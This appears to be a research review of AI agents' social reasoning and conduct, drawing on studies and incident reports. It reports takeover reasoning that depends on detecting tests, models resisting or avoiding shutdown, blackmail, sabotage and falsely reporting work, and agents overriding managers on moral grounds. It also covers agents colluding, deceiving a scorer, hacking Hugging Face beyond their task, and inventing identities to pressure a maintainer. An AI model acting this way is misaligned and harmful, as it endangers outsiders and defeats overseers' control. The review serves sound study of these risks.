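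An agent that got better at detecting tests could become more willing to attempt a takeover. In the earlier example, an agent that expected 0.7 from behaving well held back from takeover if it thought the chance of a test was above about 22%. Suppose half its opportunities are tests, and it correctly identifies 75% of both tests and real situations. An opportunity that looks real still has a 25% chance of being a test, so the agent behaves well. If its accuracy rises to 90%, that chance falls to 10% and the agent attempts a takeover.

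The agent with poor prospects holds back only when the chance of a test is above 89%. At 75% accuracy, it attempts a takeover even when it suspects a test, so people can catch it. At 90% accuracy, an opportunity that looks like a test has a 90% chance of being one, so the agent behaves well there but still attacks when the situation looks real. The same improvement that makes the contented agent dangerous therefore makes this one harder to detect.

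### Changing people's minds

An agent that wants something from people has to influence them as well as predict what they think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could change people's opinions more than skilled humans could. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

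| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind it.

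In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with an AI to raise money for the charity Save the Children, for which the firm had previously raised more than £800,000. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount and speed of the AI's writing explained most of its lead in changing opinions, so these results don't prove that AI understands people better than debaters and canvassers do. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made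 from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion across both humans and AIs.

A tie with elite debaters still suggests that the AI chose its arguments about as well as they did. But an agent can gain influence just by saying more, without deeply understanding the person it is talking to. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

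The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Outside a study, a busy person with a settled opinion might stop after the first reply.

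### Whether understanding brings caring

Most people feel some wish to help when they see that someone is in distress, but research on psychopathic traits shows that a person can recognize distress without wanting to help. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), the psychologist Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and other boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies were about as good as the comparison group at working out what others thought, but reported less concern for victims of aggression. The boys with autism had more trouble working out what others thought, but their concern for victims was similar to the comparison group's.

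In a 2013 brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, offenders with psychopathy watched films of hands touching each other lovingly or painfully. Their brains responded less than other people's in areas involved in sharing another person's feelings. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. The offenders seemed able to share the feelings but did so less readily without being told to.

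These studies concern human brains, so we can't infer from them what a language model feels, if anything. They do show that it's possible to score well on a theory-of-mind test while having little concern for others.

The donation experiment shows that a caring manner is weak evidence of an AI's aims. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but the researchers had instructed it to raise money with facts about what donations achieve. In the other experiments, AI argued for whichever policy the researchers assigned.

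One result in OpenAI's report on Astra comes closer to measuring concern for others. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, where the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The explanation seems to have changed Astra's behaviour, which could reflect concern for those harmed, but it might also have worked as an instruction to be careful or as a clue that someone was checking.

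A better experiment would measure understanding and concern separately in the same model. Researchers could first ask the model what a person in some situation believes and fears, then offer it a gain from exploiting that fear. If the model answered correctly and took the gain, a lack of understanding would not explain its choice. Experiments with games, where one player's gain can be another's loss, use some of this design.

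### Many people over many months

In a false-belief test, a model answers questions about a character who can't react to its answers. The logistics agent would deal with managers, drivers, suppliers and rival systems that watch what it does and adjust. If it exaggerates a shortage in March to get more servers, the warehouse manager may trust its April forecast less, and the agent has to notice this change.

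The number of beliefs to track grows quickly with each level of beliefs about beliefs. Ten parties can hold ten views on whether a supplier is about to fail, 90 beliefs about one another's views, and 810 beliefs at the next level. Most of these will never matter. Test questions usually specify which belief to consider, but a capable agent has to work out which ones matter. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to this task by testing whether models can bring about beliefs through planning and action.

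Long contact could also make an agent more influential than the persuasion experiments suggest. Even if the effect of one conversation fades within months, an agent that talks to the same manager every morning can make its case again. It could also learn which arguments she accepts and which colleagues she trusts. But she would have months to check its claims against events, unlike the participants in a 14-minute chat.

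Deceiving a group over time requires more social awareness than dealing honestly with it. An agent that tells ten people different stories has to remember what it told each person, and any of the 45 pairs might compare what they heard. An honest agent can give everyone the same account. An AI with a complete record of its conversations would keep track of its stories more easily than a human liar, but it would still have to guess who talks to whom.

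## Experiments on cooperation, conflict and self-preservation

An agent that knows what a partner believes can use that knowledge to help the partner or to exploit it. Researchers study this choice by putting language models into games, simulated crises and tasks that someone interrupts.

### When future rewards make cooperation pay

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told models that they would get 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it would get 5 and the other would get nothing. In a single round, a player that only wants points should defect, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two players who reason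 this way get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the logistics agent and a haulier face this choice every week, and after each week there is a probability δ that they will deal with each other again. The haulier cooperates until the agent cheats and then never cooperates again. If the agent always cooperates, it can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

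If it cheats from the start, it gets 5 in the first week and 1 in each later week, so it can expect

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

A more forgiving haulier is easier to exploit. A haulier using the strategy called tit-for-tat copies whatever the agent did last, so the agent can cheat one week, cooperate the next while the haulier punishes it, and then cheat again. This plan is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation beats it only if δ is above 2/3.

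A known last round also weakens cooperation. If the two will deal with each other for exactly ten weeks, the agent gets 30 by always cooperating but 32 by cheating in week ten, when the unforgiving haulier can no longer respond. The haulier has the same reason to cheat in week ten. Nothing that happens in week nine can then affect week ten, so both have reason to cheat in week nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Game theorists call this backward induction. People follow it only partly, and Affonso puts their cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%.

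### How models play these games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most with an announced length of ten rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the first round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and 56.9% of last rounds.

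Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated to earn more points later. Affonso thinks Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, though he says it may just not have applied backward induction. The difference would matter to people facing a powerful AI. A successful takeover is like a last round, because nobody could punish the AI afterwards, so cooperation that depends on future rewards would end there.

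The overall rates are hard to compare because the models did not all face the same partners. The nine larger models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and only once in each condition. The other 16 also played each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 49% of the time overall with partners that cooperate half the time, and 84% with partners that cooperate nine times in ten. GPT-5 Nano's low rate depends less on its partners, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after they had cooperated. The preprint's abstract and methods section also give different numbers of trials.

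Affonso found that a model's cooperation could be predicted better from its developer than from its size, but it also changed between a developer's older and newer models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that tested one model before letting it negotiate would therefore have to test the next one too.

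If models cooperated because of future rewards, they should cooperate more when another meeting is more likely. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation, reports that changing the probability of another meeting (δ) made little difference. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Most of the models made no such adjustment. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. Many models therefore don't seem to be weighing future rewards, although Gemini 3 Pro clearly reacted when the rules specified a last round.

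CoopEval also let players propose contracts. Players readily accepted the winning proposal, and choosing an action was then simple. This fits Salib and Goldstein's view that contracts help agents cooperate. However, the rules of a game can guarantee that a contract holds, and an AI strong enough to ignore a court would not be bound in that way.

### Cooperation with similar agents

Models also respond to information about their partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected almost every time in an ordinary single-round prisoner's dilemma, the exception being GPT-4o, the oldest. The experimenters then told each model how similar the other player was to it, as a score from 0% to 100%. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%.

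An agent can have a reason to cooperate without caring about its partner. Suppose it thinks its partner will make the same choice it does with probability q. With Affonso's payoffs, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The choices of two copies of one model might match that often, but those of a model and a human usually wouldn't.

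This result is relevant to coalitions of AIs because it fits Ngo's expectation that an AGI would trust its own copies most. But in the experiment, the only evidence of similarity was a number in the prompt, and nobody outside the game could lose anything.

### Reasoning, imitation and the wording of prompts

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering cooperated less, in most cases, than models that don't. They compared the two in single-round games, running 100 trials of each. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute points to a pot, which is doubled and then shared equally. A player therefore gets back only half a point for each point contributed, although the group as a whole gains.

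| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

Defecting earns the most points in a single round, so the reasoning models may have defected only because they were better at finding what they took to be the correct answer. But the pattern continued when groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less.

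Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, because extended thinking barely changed its choices. Reasoning seems to help a model pursue whatever goals it already has, which fits the distinction Pinker and Bostrom both drew between means and ends.

Models might also cooperate because they are copying people, or because they recognise a famous game. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce average human behaviour even without being told to play particular characters. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters to make the games harder to recognise, but a model could still identify the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. If a model is only imitating, we can infer less from its choices about what it would do in a situation no human has written about.

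*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked four newer models for complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rather than single answers, and ran those strategies as computer programs. The strategies leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Small changes in wording can still change how a model behaves. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models against each other, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but less well when players had to coordinate. In the paper's 2023 version, GPT-4 never forgave a partner that had defected once. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the partner could make mistakes, which suggests that its refusal to forgive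 was not a fixed trait.

### Shared resources and successive generations

Taking too much from a shared resource can hurt everyone, including the agent that takes it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether models avoid this. In GovSim, five copies of the same model share a resource and decide how much to take each month (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025).

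Suppose a lake holds up to 100 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 each a month forever. If each takes 15, only 25 fish remain, and the next month starts with 50. The agents must then cut their catch to 5 each to stop the decline.

Only the largest and most capable models of 2024 ever sustained the shared resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential. In some tests, the experimenters also reminded the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. They suspected that the agents failed partly because they could not predict long-term consequences, which would be a lack of foresight rather than of goodwill. These results are too old to use for estimating how often today's models would fail.

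*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied cooperation that depends on reputation. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice as much. No pair met twice, but donors could see how their partner had recently treated others. The six richest agents then went on to the next generation, joined by six new ones that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs with each model.

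Generosity grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting improvement, and GPT-4o agents gave less over time. In the three Claude runs where generosity grew, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation may not get started below some threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

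When donors could also pay to destroy a partner's units, the Claude agents became richer and the Gemini agents poorer. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14.29% of encounters, while Claude agents used it in 0.06%. The threat of punishment alone may explain the Claude agents' gains, but luck could too.

The experiment is a small test of Hendrycks's claim that competition makes AIs selfish. Selection kept the richest agents, and in some Claude runs this favoured generous ones, because agents could see who had been mean and give those agents less. But agents may also have changed for reasons other than selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The second term of the Price equation covers this kind of change.

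Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a design that can separate them by comparing populations that face selection with one that doesn't. The agents also don't know the market's rules, so they can't plan around them.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In these games a defector gains a few points, and the worst the other player can do is defect in return. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models far more destructive options. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a territorial or political crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

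On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and informed only the model whose action it had replaced.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
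|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part in 14 games, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war once. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's cases, though it had already chosen very violent actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions.

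GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. One possible reason, based on Carlsmith's framework, is that a leader who is losing near a deadline can expect little from restraint, so even a failed attack may seem hardly worse. A rational agent should then accept a much lower chance of success. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

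The models also used their understanding of each other to deceive. At low levels of violence, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Gemini 3 Flash twice cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Rivera and colleagues also found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simpler scenarios.

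These games are good evidence that some models would give dangerous advice in a crisis, but weak evidence of a wish to dominate, because the experiment made the models rival leaders, gave them something to win and told some of them that they would lose allies if they backed down. A model might treat this as a strategy game in which nobody dies. If a government used that model for real decisions and didn't notice that the model was treating them as a game, the result could be as bad as if the model did wish to dominate.

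### When someone asks an agent to stop

Omohundro's imaginary chess robot had a reason to resist being unplugged. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how modern agents respond to a request to stop work. They took recorded software tasks, inserted a stop request at some point, and let a model respond. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator.

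Seven models each received six kinds of request to stop, at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Failure rates varied widely around these averages. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, failed to stop in 18.2% of the recorded sessions in which the message simply told it to stop.

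Being able to verify a request made a large difference. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, including a separate test in which the experimenters hid a false stop request in a file or search result, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check the request | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Stopped wrongly for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
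| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On Terminal-Bench 2, suspicion was the most common reason models gave for not stopping, accounting for 38.6% of failures. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about who is speaking. If an agent can't check who sent a request, suspicion may lead it to ignore its operator, but obeying every request would make it easy to sabotage.

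Doubt about whether the request was real doesn't explain all the failures. In the recorded developer sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was real. Across the three sets of tasks, models explained between 12% and 26% of failures by saying that the task should take priority. Some models said they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop and told that its computing budget was almost gone, and it responded by hurrying to complete the work.

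This is a mild form of what Omohundro predicted, since the models put the task ahead of the shutdown. None of the main categories of stated reasons concerned survival, although a small "other" category combines several less common reasons. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour, and the models gave no reason in about half the failures on the first set of programming problems.

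Biyani and colleagues point out that their test would count an agent as fully obedient even if it had persuaded its operator never to send a request. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions. An agent that had learned a bad goal in training might resist more strongly.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would switch them off. Some avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems. When the instructions told models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 avoided it 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 did so 72% of the time.

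*Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats most results other than Grok 4's as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown when a request and its reasons are clear. That is a fair claim about models in general, but it is less reassuring about safety, because one widely used model that keeps avoiding shutdown could do a lot of harm.

### Blackmail, role-play and retraining

In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers called this behavior agentic misalignment. Critics could reasonably say that the scenario left the models few other ways to protect their goals and resembled the plot of a thriller.

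Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Anthropic's Claude 4 models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as they predicted a fictional AI would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The model's safety training seems to have shaped the character called Claude more than the other characters the model could play.

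Whether a model is role-playing matters more for how to fix the problem than for how dangerous it is. A model that can send real emails could ruin someone's career while acting out a story. But if the motive comes from fiction, developers may be able to remove it by changing what the model learns about how AIs behave.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. They first retrained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

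A much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the test worked better still, lowering the rate to about 1%. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

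The models couldn't have learned about the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's report, because their initial training ended before the report was published. They could still have recognised the situation as a test, and Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, a report from the German technology news site, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment. For Haiku 4.5 itself, the score means less than it seems to, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 in the same way. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5 did. Training aimed at a test can therefore hide a problem that remains elsewhere.

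Training can also make a model behave worse in ways nobody intended. Affonso cites work by Betley and colleagues in which further training on a narrow task produced bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Another possible cause is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The model might then carry the habit into other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether something like this explained the blackmail. They found that misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, so they blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training instead. Most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. Their finding concerns one developer's methods, and a model trained with different rewards could still learn to cheat.

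### Goals that nobody assigned

An agent with a standing aim to dominate would seek control across unrelated tasks, even when a task gave it no reason to. Most of these experiments can't detect such an aim because they give the model a goal and then put a person or rival in the way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, came closer to detecting one by looking for cases where models acted against their instructions on their own initiative.

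In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned to remove parts of an AI model connected with its ability to examine itself. The agent had already objected out of concern for that model's welfare, but its manager had overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one of the secret cases, it reported that the job had gone normally, then admitted the truth when the manager asked direct questions. Nine other models interfered openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, by pausing the work or changing files and telling the team. Of those nine, only Kimi K2.6 also interfered secretly, in one run.

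These models overrode people because of a moral concern, which is very different from wanting power. The team still lost control, and an AI that always trusted its own moral judgement over its managers' could become very hard to correct. But the agent learned of its earlier objections by reading the laboratory's messages, so the scenario had supplied the concern, and the model was partly continuing a role that someone had written for it.

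Another scenario makes a single underlying drive look less likely, because the same model was too obedient in one run and disobedient in another. A company founder asked an agent to help close his business, and the agent came across signs that he was hiding a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors misleading figures and removed the record of the payment, but refused to invent board approval. In another, it went against the founder's wishes and warned the investors.

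No experiment described here has shown a model seeking lasting control over people for its own sake. But the tests could easily miss a rare tendency. A model that secretly sabotaged its work in 10% of runs would have about a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and they used some models more than others in that search. A low rate for a particular model might therefore only mean that they had not found a situation in which it would behave badly.

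In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test, which it did more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. If it believed that the laboratory was imaginary, it may have had less reason to hold back, but there were too few runs to tell.

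## How AI agents have behaved outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Although the test was artificial, the agents attacked real computers outside it, so the incident is evidence of how agents treat outsiders that experimenters didn't include in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disclosed similar cases the same summer.

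### An attack that grew out of impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, known as the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. Some tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

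The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents had written and done. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

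On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they thought they couldn't use this method, because they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

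OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive a reader they wrongly guessed was there, and they reasoned in detail about what that reader would believe.

The agents targeted Hugging Face to search its private files for details of how the scorer worked. Hundreds of them joined the attack on 11 July. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until a week later.

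METR used an AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven cited getting the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, but METR thinks solutions mattered less than the scorer, since many agents were already sure that their task had no solution. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

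### How the agents worked together

Agents on the message board shared discoveries freely and divided up the work. One long-running agent took over the notes of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing jobs. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some began signing messages cryptographically so readers could check who wrote them.

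The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In one case, other agents urged one with a very large computing budget to end its run early, because what happened next might reveal how the scoring worked. The agent, which believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, agreed and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In Carlsmith's framework, an agent with poor prospects also has little to lose by taking a risk, but in this case the benefit would go to others.

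This generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer in this way prepared to do it, but called it off minutes before submitting its own work, having decided that the risk to its task was too high.

METR found only a few cases of explicit trade, including one in which two agents each agreed to look after a file for the other in case one of them crashed. Unlike most of the reasoning models in Li and Shirado's public goods game, the agents didn't seem to free-ride, although any of them could easily have left the general research to others and worked only on its own task.

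Agents had less reason to compete on the message board than in that game, because one agent's passing score took nothing away from another. Most of them were also copies of a single model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate with other agents. Two logistics agents bidding for the same trucks would have neither of these reasons to help each other, so the board is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a market. It is better evidence about coalitions of copies. These agents began helping each other almost as soon as they met, which fits Ngo's view that copies would trust each other.

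Their cooperation could also outlast any one agent. The board's founder passed its findings to a successor with more budget left. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. If agents hand unfinished projects to successors, an agent's short time horizon protects people less than Carlsmith's framework implies.

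### What the agents did about people outside the task

METR found that the agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained its decision to carry on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicts earlier news coverage, such as Fortune's (2026) July report that the agents may not even have considered their actions cheating.

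When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined. That proportion doesn't apply to all the agents OpenAI was testing. The 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and many had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, but a fellow agent vetoed the plan because it involved manipulating a real person. Concern for outsiders ruled out some actions but was rarely enough to stop the attack. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts similar behavior from an agent that cares slightly about a region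 whose resources it can use.

METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One thought it wasn't its job to report exposed credentials, and another saw no way to contact anyone. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. In about 7% of transcripts, they successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions, always in small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. But they sometimes misled people at Hugging Face, for example by labelling a malicious change to its code as a routine diagnostic.

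These findings about motive may be too favorable to the agents. There was too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

### Pressure on a software maintainer, and three more breaches

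AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which agents dealt with people more directly. In late July, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

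In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused. The agent had enough social awareness to work out whose approval it needed and how to apply pressure, but it used that awareness to deceive the maintainer.

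Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, so the 122 runs were not independent trials. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort. A figure such as nine runs in 43 is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

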